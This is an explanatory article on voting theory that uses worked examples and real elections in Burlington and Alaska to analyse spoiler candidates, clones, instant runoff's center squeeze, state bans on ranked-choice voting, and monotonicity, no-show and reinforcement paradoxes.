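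With a 60–40 split, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush, or 36 times the margin. Some of Nader's supporters would no doubt have stayed home without him, but even if only one in ten had voted, Gore would still have gained nearly 2,000.

This argument has a gap, because 60 percent is an upper limit. Herron and Lewis call it that because their ten counties were more Democratic than the country as a whole. Gore needed the support of about 50.3 percent of Nader's voters, and the true share could be lower than that. But about half of Nader's Florida votes came from those ten counties. If 60 percent is right for them, Bush would have kept his lead only if Nader's voters in the rest of the state preferred Bush to Gore by about 59 to 41. That is unlikely, because a national exit poll put Gore's share of Nader voters' second choices between 59 and 78 percent. Nader was very probably a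 spoiler, assuming the campaign would have gone the same way without him.

Herron and Lewis put more weight on how close the result was, and they point out that even James Harris of the Socialist Workers Party, with 562 votes in Florida, got more than the margin. But for Harris to have cost Gore the state, at least 550 of those 562 voters would have had to prefer Gore to Bush. A minor candidate can be a spoiler only if their total exceeds the margin and their voters would have divided unevenly enough between the leaders to change the result.

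### Clones

Many Nader voters apparently ranked Bush between Nader and Gore. Theorists usually begin with the simpler case of clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, in any order.

Candidates are clones if they occupy neighboring places on every ballot. B and C are clones in Borda's 21-voter election, and so are B, C, D and E in the 55-voter example, because every voter there ranks A either first or last. The word is a little misleading, since voters don't have to think clones are alike, and the 55 voters disagree sharply about which of the four is best.

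The economist Nicolaus Tideman turned this into a test for voting rules in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), where he describes the test as generalizing the requirement that a rule avoid plurality's vote splitting. Suppose we remove one clone from a set and leave at least one other. If a clone won before, a clone must still win, but the criterion does not specify which one. If an outsider won before, the same outsider must still win.

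Plurality fails the test on Borda's ballots because the outsider A wins when both clones run and loses when only one does. Clones hurt one another under plurality, so similar candidates have a reason to agree on one of them before the election.

Under the Borda count, clones can help one another. Suppose three voters rank A above B and two rank B above A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If B′, a copy of B whom every voter ranks just below B, also runs, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B′'s 2.

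| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B | A, B, B′ |
| 2 | B, A | B, B′, A |

A now gets 6 points from its three first places. B gets 3 points from A's supporters and 4 from its own, so B wins by 7 to 6, and B′ comes last with 2. None of the five voters has changed their mind about A and B. Adding B′ changed the result because each of B's supporters now ranks B two places above A, while A's supporters still rank A only one place above B.

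More copies have a larger effect. If k copies stand just below B on every ballot, B can win if more than 1/(k + 2) of the voters prefer B to A. Nine copies would be enough for B to win if only 10 percent of the voters preferred B to A.

The trick works only if all three of A's supporters rank B above B′. If one of them put B′ above B, A and B would tie at 6 points each. A's side could also add a copy, A′. If every voter ranked A′ just below A, A would win again, by 11 to 9. Each side then has a reason to nominate as many candidates as it can, and a party that can afford to run more of them has an advantage unrelated to what the voters think.

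### How transfers protect clones

Instant runoff passes Tideman's test if voters rank all the clones. On Borda's 21 ballots, C has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. All six of C's supporters rank B second, so B beats A by 13 to 8. Either B or C would have beaten A by the same score in a two-candidate race.

The same thing happens in larger elections. Suppose a ballot currently counts for one clone, and that clone goes out while others remain. The next remaining candidate on the ballot must be another clone, because the voter ranked them all together. The clones' combined vote therefore stays the same, and so do the totals of all the outsiders. By the time only one clone remains, that candidate has every vote that a single candidate would have had in place of the whole group. From then on, the count proceeds exactly as it would have if the others had never run. (A tie for last place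 could complicate this, depending on how officials break it.)

A runoff scoring rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest score and rescores the rest. It might count first choices, as instant runoff does, or Borda points. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that instant runoff, which they call the single transferable vote, is the only runoff scoring rule that satisfies a version of independence of clones.

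Other types of rule can resist clones too. Tideman proposed one that ranks the candidates using their head-to-head results, starting with the largest margin and following each later result unless it conflicts with those already used. He claimed that it was at least "almost always" independent of clones. On Borda's ballots it elects C, who beats both rivals. Instant runoff also rejects A, but it elects B because it eliminates C before comparing the two. A rule that passes Tideman's test can still have spoilers who are not clones, and instant runoff does.

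Voters must also rank enough candidates. Suppose the six voters who rank C first on Borda's ballots mark nobody else. When C is eliminated, their ballots are exhausted, meaning they rank no remaining candidate, and A beats B by 8 to 7. Clones can split their vote under instant runoff, just as they would under plurality, if enough of their supporters rank only one candidate.

### Two Dan Sullivans

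In November 2026, two men named Dan Sullivan were on the ballot for one of Alaska's seats in the United States Senate. One was the sitting Republican senator, and the other was a retired teacher who had joined the party two days before he filed to run. Their opponents were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and Gerald Heikes, another Republican. According to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026), the ballot listed the senator as "Dan S. Sullivan", with his party and a note that he was the incumbent, and the teacher as "Daniel J. Sullivan Jr.", with no party label.

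These are the certified shares of first choices, as reported in The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*.

| Candidate | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Mary Peltola | 50.14% |
| Dan S. Sullivan | 45.78% |
| Gerald Heikes | 2.12% |
| Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. | 1.65% |

Alaska uses instant runoff for this election, but Peltola had a majority of first choices. Under the rules in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026), she therefore won on the first count, and officials transferred no ballots.

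The namesake's votes could not have changed that. If all his supporters had voted for the senator instead, the senator would have had 47.43 percent, still well behind Peltola. Adding all of Heikes's votes would have brought him to only 49.55 percent. Before certification, President Trump said the votes of these two candidates would have been enough for the senator to win. KYUK's *Mary Peltola wins U.S. Senate seat in Alaska* (2026) reported that his figures were out of date and Peltola by then had nearly 1,600 more votes than her three opponents combined.

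Plurality voting would have given the same result. In the 17 November count that Hanson reports, Peltola led the senator by 12,458 votes (144,302 to 131,844), and the namesake had only 4,760.

Hanson also recounts a New York Times report that people working with Peltola's campaign were involved in efforts to recruit the second Sullivan. The campaign denied this, and the second Sullivan said he, himself, had decided to run. According to KYUK, promoting spoilers is generally legal in Alaska and fairly common. In the same race, a political committee linked to the Republicans spent more than $346,000 on a second Democrat, who finished sixth in the August primary and missed the November ballot because only the top four advanced.

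Transfers could have mattered in a closer race. Suppose Peltola had finished 3,000 votes ahead of the senator but without a majority. She would have won under plurality, and the namesake's 4,760 votes might well have decided the result. Under instant runoff, officials would have eliminated the namesake first and transferred his ballots to their next choices, so the senator could have recovered any that listed him next.

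That would have worked for people who ranked both Sullivans. Boston 25 News' *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026) reports that lawyers for the state used this point to defend the ballot. It would not have helped anyone who picked the wrong Sullivan by mistake and ranked nobody else, because that ballot would have dropped out of the count. A namesake is also not necessarily a clone, since a supporter of the senator who saw the other man as a decoy might well have ranked him last. The Division of Elections publishes the cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every ballot its scanners read, so anyone can count how many of the namesake's supporters ranked the senator second.

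## Why can instant runoff eliminate the candidate who beats every rival?

The second Dan Sullivan was not a clone of the senator. FairVote, a group that campaigns for instant runoff, used Alaska's cast vote record to run the count that officials never needed. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that 34 percent of the namesake's ballots would have gone to Peltola and only 23 percent to the senator. In a closer race, those transfers would have helped Peltola.

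A spoiler who is not a clone can still change the result of an instant-runoff election, and can even make the Condorcet winner lose. Here is an example with 100 voters.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | M | R |
| 32 | R | M | L |
| 15 | M | L | R |
| 13 | M | R | L |

L, M and R are the left, middle and right candidates. M beats L by 60 to 40 because R's supporters all prefer M to L. M also beats R, by 68 to 32, because L's supporters all prefer M to R. But M has only 28 first choices, against 40 for L and 32 for R, so instant runoff eliminates M first. Fifteen of M's ballots then go to L and 13 to R, and L wins by 55 to 45.

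R is a spoiler. If R had not run, R's 32 supporters would have ranked M first, and M would have beaten L by 60 to 40. Because R ran, L won, though all 32 rank L last. R and M are not clones, since 15 voters rank L between them, so this result does not break Tideman's rule about clones.

Plurality and the two-round runoff also elect L here. The Borda count elects M, with 128 points to L's 95 and R's 77.

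### The center squeeze

M is broadly acceptable but is eliminated early for having few first choices, a pattern called center squeeze. A Condorcet winner who reaches the final round of an instant runoff always wins it, because that round is a head-to-head contest. Instant runoff can therefore fail to elect the Condorcet winner only by eliminating that candidate earlier. With three candidates, that happens only if the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices, which is impossible for a candidate with more than a third of them.

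A candidate in the middle is especially at risk because rivals on either side take away first choices. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and rank the candidates by closeness, with L at 30, M at 50 and R at 70. Everyone below 40 ranks L first and everyone above 60 ranks R first, which leaves M with the 20 percent in between. M is eliminated first, even though M would beat either rival head-to-head by 60 percent to 40.

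With voters spread evenly, M cannot gain first choices by moving between L and R, because M's share is always half the distance between them. If L and R moved in to 40 and 60, M would have only 10 percent. With L and R equally far from the center, M at 50 would avoid last place only if they stood further out than about 17 and 83.

M therefore gets fewer first choices as L and R become more moderate, but eliminating M then matters less because the winner is close to M anyway. Eliminating M does more harm if most voters are clustered near the two ends. M can then have very few first choices even if L and R are far apart, and the winner may be a long way from the middle voter.

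### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, used instant runoff to elect its mayor in March 2009. The incumbent was Bob Kiss of the Vermont Progressive Party. His main opponents were the Republican Kurt Wright, the Democrat Andy Montroll, and the independent Dan Smith. The city released all 8,980 ballots, so anyone can repeat the count.

| Round | Wright | Kiss | Montroll | Smith | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
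| 1 | 2,951 | 2,585 | 2,063 | 1,306 | – |
| 2 | 3,294 | 2,981 | 2,554 | – | 151 |
| 3 | 4,061 | 4,313 | – | – | 606 |

The first row omits the few write-in votes and the 35 votes for James Simpson of the Green Party. Simpson, the write-ins and Smith were all eliminated after the first round. Montroll was then 427 votes behind Kiss and was eliminated next. His ballots favored Kiss over Wright by 1,332 to 767, enough for Kiss to overtake Wright.

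The same ballots give these head-to-head results, with the row candidate's votes in each cell.

| | over Montroll | over Kiss | over Wright | over Smith | over Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll | – | 4,064 | 4,597 | 4,570 | 6,262 |
| Kiss | 3,476 | – | 4,313 | 3,944 | 5,514 |
| Wright | 3,664 | 4,061 | – | 3,971 | 5,270 |
| Smith | 2,997 | 3,576 | 3,793 | – | 5,570 |
| Simpson | 591 | 844 | 1,310 | 721 | – |

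Montroll beat all four opponents head to head. The pairwise majorities form a consistent order, with Montroll first, then Kiss, Wright, Smith and Simpson. Plurality would have elected Wright, IRV elected Kiss, and a Condorcet-consistent rule would have elected Montroll.

By combining the two tables, we can work out what the voters behind each of the last three candidates thought of the other two.

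| Ballots in round 2 | Prefer Montroll | Prefer Kiss | Prefer Wright | Rank neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 3,294 | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 |
| Kiss, 2,981 | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 |
| Montroll, 2,554 | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 |

Wright's voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by three to one, and Kiss's voters preferred Montroll to Wright by more than five to one. IRV used neither of these preferences, only those in the bottom row, because Wright and Kiss both reached the final round. Among these three candidates, Wright was the spoiler, since without him Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476.

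FairVote counted the election as a success because IRV had stopped Wright from winning on a split vote. IRV did do that, and a majority preferred Kiss to Wright. But Wright was also the spoiler, though people don't usually think of the candidate with the most first choices as one.

### Alaska, August 2022

In August 2022, the year Alaska first used IRV, the state held a special election for its only seat in the House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, reconstruct the count from the ballot data, leaving out a few write-in votes.

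| Round | Peltola | Palin | Begich | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,799 | 58,974 | 53,810 | – |
| 2 | 91,277 | 86,044 | – | 11,262 |

The first-choice shares of 40, 31 and 29 percent nearly match those of L, R and M in the 100-voter example, and the election followed the same course. Begich was eliminated first. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin and 15,478 to Peltola, which left Peltola ahead.

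| Contest | Result | Rank neither |
|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,229 to 63,621 | 23,733 |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,888 to 79,458 | 21,237 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,277 to 86,044 | 11,262 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner and Palin the spoiler. If Palin had not run, Begich would have beaten Peltola.

(Graham-Squire and McCune print the score between Begich and Peltola as 93,052 to 79,558, which does not fit their own table of ballots. They seem to have added the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second to Palin's first choices instead of Begich's. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, process the same ballots slightly differently, and their table gives 87,989 to 79,434.)

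Relatively few voters ranked Begich first, but about 81,500 ranked him second, behind Peltola or Palin. Only 8,306 ranked both of them above him.

Plurality would also have elected Peltola if voters had made the same first choices. In both Burlington and Alaska, going back to plurality would still have failed to elect the candidate who beat every rival.

### The voters who ranked neither

The 21,237 Alaskans who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune, like Fox and Bruyns, treat candidates missing from a ballot as tied for last place. A ballot that ranks only Palin therefore counts for her against each of the other two but not in the contest between them.

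On this reading, Begich beat Peltola with the support of 52.5 percent of the voters who had a recorded preference between them, but only 46.6 percent of everyone who voted. Montroll was preferred to Kiss by 54 percent of those who ranked at least one of the two, and by 45 percent of all voters. Someone could fairly object that neither Begich nor Montroll had the support of a majority of all voters.

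The actual winners, Peltola and Kiss, also fell short of a majority of all the ballots, finishing with 48.4 percent and 48.0 percent. IRV guarantees its winner a majority only of the ballots still in the count, so its defenders cannot demand more than that from Begich and Montroll.

The missing preferences probably would not have changed who the Condorcet winner was. To beat Begich head to head, Peltola would have needed about 70 percent of the voters who ranked only Palin, but 90 percent of the Palin supporters who did rank another candidate chose Begich. To beat Montroll, Kiss would have needed about 70 percent of the 1,440 people who ranked neither of them. Most of those people supported Wright, and the Wright supporters who did express a preference strongly favored Montroll.

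People who rank one candidate may differ from people who rank several. Huang cites a poll in which Alaskans who ranked only one candidate said they liked only that one, and such voters may have no preference among the others. But indifferent voters would not have helped Peltola catch up with Begich, or Kiss with Montroll. Begich and Montroll were very likely preferred to each of their opponents.

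The missing second choices probably did not change the result of the final rounds either. If the 11,262 voters who ranked only Begich had split between Palin and Peltola as his other supporters did, Palin would have gained about 3,100 votes on Peltola, which is less than the 5,233 she trailed by.

### Should the middle candidate have won?

Defenders of IRV can argue that it was right to eliminate Montroll and Begich, because first choices measure core support. A candidate who is acceptable to everyone but hardly anyone's favorite may have trouble governing. In an extreme case, 49 voters rank the candidates LMR, 49 rank them RML and two rank M first. M is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 51 to 49, but many people would find it odd to elect a candidate with 2 percent of the first choices.

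But Montroll and Begich both had substantial support when they were eliminated. Montroll had 28 percent of the ballots, less than five points behind Kiss, and Begich was less than three points behind Palin. Palin's slightly larger core of supporters was a weak reason to prefer her as Peltola's opponent, since Begich would have beaten Palin head-to-head by more than 37,000 votes.

First choices also depend on who else is running. Montroll had fewer first choices than Kiss with Wright in the race, but would have had more than Kiss without Wright, even though no voter's opinion of Montroll would have changed. If core support is about how voters feel toward a candidate, first choices are a poor measure of it, because they can change this much when someone else withdraws.

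A better argument for IRV is that a voter's lower rankings can never hurt a candidate the voter ranked higher, because officials look at a second choice only after the first has been eliminated. Head-to-head counts don't generally give this guarantee. Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV. In the 100-voter example, M wins. But if 37 of L's 40 supporters had ranked only L, R would have beaten M by 32 to 31, creating a cycle. IRV would then have elected L, so L's supporters made their favorite lose by honestly ranking M second.

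That guarantee also causes the squeeze. To ensure that L's supporters can't hurt L by ranking a second choice, IRV must leave their second choices uncounted while L is still in the race, and M needs those votes to avoid elimination. R's 32 supporters get the same protection, but it doesn't help them, because R loses anyway and IRV never counts their preference for M over L.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected to this unevenness. Fox and Bruyns quote his complaint that the single transferable vote is "quasi-chaotic" because it gives the later choices of some voters as much weight as the first choices of others. In Burlington, the count used the later choices of Montroll's supporters to decide between Kiss and Wright, but it never used the preferences of Wright's supporters between Kiss and Montroll. One can reply that Wright's supporters still had their favorite in the race and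 Montroll's did not. That is a fair description of how the count works, but it still disregarded the 1,510 Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss.

Defenders also argue that IRV is hard to manipulate. In the same 100-voter example, 19 of L's supporters could have falsely ranked R above M, a tactic called burying. R would then have beaten M by 51 to 49, again creating a cycle, and the same fallback would have elected L. Burying cannot work under IRV because a ballot's lower rankings count only after its first choice is eliminated, which is also why an honest second choice cannot hurt the first.

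Voters can also vote tactically by deserting a favorite who seems unlikely to win. James Green-Armytage and his colleagues studied this tactic with several models of how people vote and, according to Graham-Squire and McCune's summary, generally found IRV much less vulnerable to it than plurality or the Borda count. Using American ballots, Fox and Bruyns also found that the variants of Borda they tested gave voters a reason to desert their favorite more often than IRV did.

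This evidence is good but incomplete, because it compares IRV only with plurality and Borda, and critics of the center squeeze mostly want a different method. In a squeeze, IRV does reward voters for abandoning their favorite, since Palin's supporters could have elected Begich by ranking him first.

Eric Pacuit, a philosopher at the University of Maryland who studies voting methods, is one of those critics. In an interview with Weiss (2026), he proposes an open primary in which each voter picks one candidate and the top three advance. At the general election, voters compare the three in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, and a candidate who beats both others wins. Pacuit calls that person the consensus choice. He sits on the board of Better Choices for Democracy, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to traditional elections.

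On the ballots above, his method would have elected M, Montroll and Begich. It might also reduce missing preferences, because a Palin supporter would have to decide whether to answer the question "Begich or Peltola?"

His other argument is about campaigns. He expects the method to reward politicians who work with the other side, because a candidate who needs to win every comparison can't risk alienating a rival's supporters. Supporters of IRV make almost the same claim for their rule. Pacuit admits that nobody knows for sure, because we can't rerun elections under different rules.

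His proposal still has a primary in which only first choices count. In the 55-voter example, the Condorcet winner, E, has only six first choices. If everyone voted for their favorite in the primary, A, B and C would advance and C would win. This is no problem with three serious candidates, as in Burlington and Alaska, but with five, the Condorcet winner can be eliminated in the primary.

In both real cases, the critics have the stronger argument about the ballots. More voters preferred Montroll to Kiss than the reverse, and more preferred Begich to Peltola, and core support is not a convincing reason to set those preferences aside. The best argument for IRV is that people might vote differently under another rule. Voters in these elections knew that their second choices couldn't hurt their first. Under a head-to-head count, some of them might have left Begich or Montroll off their ballots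 or ranked them lower than they sincerely would. These two elections can't show how many would have done so.

### Repeals, bans and votes to keep it

Burlington's voters repealed IRV in March 2010, a year after Kiss's victory, by 3,972 votes to 3,669. Some campaigners for repeal objected that IRV had eliminated the most popular moderate. But Kiss had also become unpopular over the finances of Burlington Telecom, and a local columnist described the vote as a referendum on him. The people who collected the signatures denied this and said their target was IRV itself. The repeal won a majority in only two of the seven wards, both strongholds of Wright, who had led on first choices but lost the final round.

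The city went back to holding a top-two runoff when no candidate gets more than 40 percent of the vote. Montroll would still have lost under that rule, because Wright and Kiss would have been the top two and, with the same voter preferences, Kiss would have won.

In March 2021, Burlington voters brought IRV back for city council elections, by 64 percent to 36, and in 2023 they extended it to other offices, including mayor. The city could first use it for those offices in March 2024.

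Alaskans have voted twice on whether to repeal their ranked-choice system. In 2024 they kept it by 743 votes, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*. In the unofficial count of 13 November 2026, repeal trailed by 18,655 votes, with 46.48 percent in favor and 53.52 percent against, according to Percival (2026) in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*.

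These votes covered more than instant runoff. The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing the sources of campaign money. KYUK reports that the system's opponents called it confusing and easy to game, and pointed to the second Dan Sullivan. Its supporters said it encouraged moderation and reduced the effect of spoilers. By late October, supporters had raised $10.4 million, four times as much as the main repeal group.

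Party loyalty seems to explain the 2024 vote better than any feature of how the votes were counted. In *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs found that Alaskan districts opposed the system almost in proportion to their support for the Republican presidential candidate. The squeeze of August 2022 had kept a Republican from winning the seat. Begich has since won it, and he kept it in 2026 under the same rules, beating the independent Bill Hill in the final round with 51.35 percent.

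Elsewhere, state legislatures have been banning IRV before most of their voters have used it. Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026) lists six bans in 2024 and six in 2025. Indiana became the 18th state with a ban in February 2026, and Ohio became the 19th in March. Indiana's bill passed the House 58 to 30 and the Senate 38 to 9, at a time when no municipality in the state was using the system (Ballotpedia, 2026).

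Legislators gave mostly practical reasons for the ban. In WVXU's *Ohio House votes overwhelmingly to ban ranked choice voting in local elections* (2026), supporters mention slow results, the cost of new equipment, confusion and the principle of one person, one vote. None of the arguments reported there concerns a Condorcet winner.

Senator Blake Doriot, who sponsored Indiana's ban on ranked choice voting, cited an Alaskan election that Republicans lost despite having more first-round votes, according to WBAA's *Effort to ban ranked choice voting moves forward at Statehouse* (2026). That description fits August 2022, when the Republicans Palin and Begich together had 112,784 first choices to Peltola's 75,799. Plurality voting would also have elected Peltola on those first choices, but a head-to-head count would have elected a Republican.

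Doriot also worried, in a press release (Indiana Senate Republicans, *Doriot*, 2026), that having to rank every candidate could amount to a vote against the one a person wanted. Under IRV, ranking other candidates lower on the ballot cannot hurt a voter's first choice, and Alaska does not require voters to rank every candidate.

Ohio's ban may not be complete. The Ohio Revised Code's *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026) makes an exception for what the state constitution permits, including home rule for cities, but withholds state funds from a city that adopts the system by ordinance. Rank the Vote Ohio, which supports IRV, believes that cities with their own charters can still adopt it by charter amendment. WVXU's *With ban taking effect soon, is there a future for ranked choice* (2026) reports that the group has been working on this with Lakewood and Cleveland Heights.

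## How can gaining votes make a candidate lose, or voting backfire?

Under instant runoff, gaining support can make a candidate lose, and voting can leave a voter worse off than staying home. People easily assume otherwise because the method does guarantee something narrower, that a voter's lower rankings cannot hurt their first choice.

The 100-voter example, with ballots of 40 LMR, 32 RML, 15 MLR and 13 MRL, shows why. L wins only because M, who would have beaten L, has four fewer first choices than R and is eliminated first. Suppose five of R's 32 supporters don't cast RML ballots.

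| What the five do | L | M | R | First out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote RML, as before | 40 | 28 | 32 | M | L beats R, 55 to 45 |
| Vote LRM | 45 | 28 | 27 | R | M beats L, 55 to 45 |
| Stay at home | 40 | 28 | 27 | R | M beats L, 55 to 40 |

### Losing by moving up

When the five vote LRM, they move L from last place to first and still rank R above M. Nobody else changes their ballot, but L loses. Instant runoff is therefore not monotonic, meaning that moving the winner up on some ballots, without reordering the other candidates, can make that candidate lose.

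L loses in the table because the five extra votes came from R, whose 32 first choices had kept M out of the final. If five new voters had voted LRM instead, R would have kept all 32, M would still have been eliminated, and L would have beaten R by 60 to 45.

Adding ballots that rank the winner first never makes that candidate lose an instant-runoff election. The new ballots stay with the winner in every round and leave the other totals unchanged, so the same rivals are eliminated in the same order. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) notes that instant runoff is immune to this kind of failure, which researchers have studied mostly in Condorcet-consistent rules.

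The result also depends on how many of R's supporters switch to L. If three switch, L still wins. If four do, R and M tie for last place. With five to nine, L loses. With 10, L and M tie in the final at 50 votes each, and with 11, L has a majority of first choices and wins immediately.

The same change in reverse gives the other type of monotonicity failure, in which a candidate wins by being ranked lower. Suppose the five had planned to vote LRM, which would have elected M, but then moved L to the bottom of their ballots. That change would have made L the winner.

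### Better off at home

The five can also elect M, whom they prefer to L, by not voting. If they vote sincerely, they elect L, their last choice. This is called the no-show paradox. It occurs when any number of RML voters from five to 19 stay home, because M starts with a 20-vote lead over L, and each absence reduces that lead by one.

Fishburn and the political scientist Steven Brams presented the paradox in *Paradoxes of Preferential Voting*, a 1983 article for a mathematics magazine. The survey *Voting Methods* reproduces their ballots.

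| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | 417 |
| ACB | 82 |
| BAC | 143 |
| BCA | 357 |
| CAB | 285 |
| CBA | 324 |

Suppose that in an instant-runoff election C has 609 first choices, B has 500 and A has 499. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 917 to 691. If two more people vote, and both rank A first, B second and C last, A has 501 first choices. B is then eliminated instead, and C beats A by 966 to 644. By voting, the two have elected their last choice instead of their second.

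A single first choice separates A from B at the bottom of the first round, so Fishburn and Brams needed only two extra voters to change which of them reaches the final. The two possible finals are very different, and neither is close.

Extra ballots can even elect a candidate whom they all rank last. McCune and Wilson found that this could have happened in the 2023 election for Ward 8 of the Minneapolis City Council. With three candidates left, Soren Stevenson had 3,640 votes, Andrea Jenkins 3,591 and Terry White 668. White was eliminated, and Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 to 3,856. If another 3,000 people had ranked White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last, Jenkins would have been eliminated instead, and Stevenson would have beaten White by 5,070 to 4,680.

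That is a weak criticism of the Minneapolis result. The ward would have needed 38 percent more voters, all voting for a candidate with 8 percent support. The two voters in the 1983 example are much easier to imagine.

### Stopping early

In the truncation paradox, voters do better by listing only some of their preferences. Felsenthal calls the no-show paradox, in which voters do better by staying home and listing none, an extreme version of it.

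In the milder version, the same five voters have a favorite, F, whom everyone else ranks last, and their full ranking is FRML. F has five first choices and is eliminated. If the five have ranked every candidate, their votes pass to R, who again has 32 to M's 28, and L wins as before. If they have listed only F, their ballots drop out of the count. R then has 27 to M's 28 and is eliminated, and M beats L by 55 to 40.

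Five voters got a worse result by ranking more candidates, but this doesn't violate the guarantee about lower rankings. Hugh Warren, a council member of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, calls it a precept of preferential voting that a later preference should neither help nor harm an earlier one. Instant runoff obeys the precept here, since F loses whatever the five voters write below F. Their extra rankings harm M because they place R above M.

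The guarantee works in only one direction, because a higher ranking can hurt a candidate ranked lower by keeping a rival in the count long enough for the lower candidate to be eliminated. The five could have avoided this without leaving most of the ballot blank. If they had listed F and then M, M would have won by 60 to 40.

Brams and Fishburn give a 21-voter example of their own in a later survey of voting systems. Seven voters rank four candidates ABCD, six rank them BACD, five CBAD and three DCBA.

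| What the three DCBA voters do | Order of elimination | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all four | D, B | A beats C, 13 to 8 |
| Mark only D | D, C | B beats A, 11 to 7 |
| Move A from last to first | D, C | B beats A, 11 to 10 |

The three voters rank A last, and they can stop A from winning either by ranking no one after D or by voting for A. As in the 100-voter example, the change helps the Condorcet winner, here B, whom instant runoff had eliminated too early.

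Brams first raised the problem in 1982, in a note on the ranked ballot that the American Mathematical Society used in its nomination procedure. The society had claimed that "there is no tactical advantage to be gained by marking few candidates". In his counterexample, 17 voters are filling two seats, and all of them rank the same candidate first. Two of the voters keep their least favorite candidate from winning the second seat by marking only their first choice.

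The society's claim was wrong, but it was not terrible advice. A short ballot helps only if ranking the next candidate would have knocked out someone else the voter wanted, and a voter rarely knows that. It can easily hurt the voter, as in Borda's 21-voter election, where C's supporters elect A by marking only C. Brams and Fishburn did not think that voters would routinely make such calculations, which are complicated and might be canceled out by those of other voters. They claimed only that ranking everyone is not always rational.

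### Winning every district and losing the election

A paradox can also arise when none of the 100 voters changes a ballot or stays home. Suppose they live in two districts, and all of L's supporters still vote LMR while all of R's supporters still vote RML.

| | L | M | R | First out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 34 | 21 | 20 | R | M beats L, 41 to 34 |
| West | 6 | 7 | 12 | L | M beats R, 13 to 12 |
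| Together | 40 | 28 | 32 | M | L beats R, 55 to 45 |

M wins both the East and the West, but goes out first when officials count all the ballots together. This is the reinforcement paradox, also called the multiple-districts paradox, which Felsenthal traces to a 1974 article by Peyton Young. M survives in each district because R comes last in the East and L comes last in the West. But each rival gets enough votes in the other district to finish ahead of M overall.

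The 1983 article also shows this paradox, using the same electorate. Fishburn and Brams divide the original 1,608 voters into districts of 588 and 1,020. A wins in both districts but is eliminated first when they are combined.

Under a scoring rule, M cannot win both regions and lose overall. If M has more points than L in the East and in the West, M also has more in total. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, report Young's converse result that scoring rules are essentially the only reasonable rules without this problem. Condorcet-consistent rules therefore have it too.

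It also affects how officials count votes. Under plurality, they can add up the totals from each polling place. Under instant runoff, a list of local winners is not enough to determine the overall winner, so officials have to bring together the number of ballots with each ranking, on paper or electronically.

McCune and Wilson's real example is the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E. Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first choices, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Cacy was eliminated, and Giessel beat Holland by 7,883 to 5,953. Yet the ballots can be divided into two groups so that Holland wins both, or divided differently so that Cacy wins both.

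But Holland's two groups were chosen to make the arithmetic work, and their members need not have anything else in common. One contains 1,614 ballots, and he wins it by 737 to 735. In the other, with 15,095 ballots, Giessel is eliminated because she is two first choices behind him. McCune and Wilson concede that the harm to a losing candidate may be "highly theoretical" in such cases, and that it would be more serious if the groups were a meaningful division of the electorate. Holland has little reason to complain, unlike a candidate who won both halves of a city but lost the mayoral election.

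### Eliminating by points

One might hope to avoid these failures with a better elimination rule, such as removing the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round.

Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, had already ruled out that way of avoiding the problem. He worked out the conditions under which a voting method is a scoring rule, which he called a point system. Such a rule is monotonic as long as higher places are worth more points. Smith found that rules that use points in successive eliminations are neither monotonic nor separable. A rule is separable if two groups that agree about a pair of candidates still agree when combined, so a rule that is not separable can produce the reinforcement paradox.

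In a single count, when a voter moves A above C, A gains points and C loses them, and both changes help A. With eliminations, A also needs an opponent it can beat to stay in the race. Taking points from C may eliminate C and leave A facing B, who beats A head-to-head. These 11 voters provide an example using Borda scores.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| BAC | 4 |
| ACB | 3 |
| CBA | 2 |
| CAB | 2 |

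A has 12 points, C has 11 and B has 10. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 7 to 4. If the two CAB voters move A into first place, A has 14 points, B still has 10 and C drops to 9. C is then eliminated, and B beats A by 6 to 5. The ordinary Borda count would have elected A both times.

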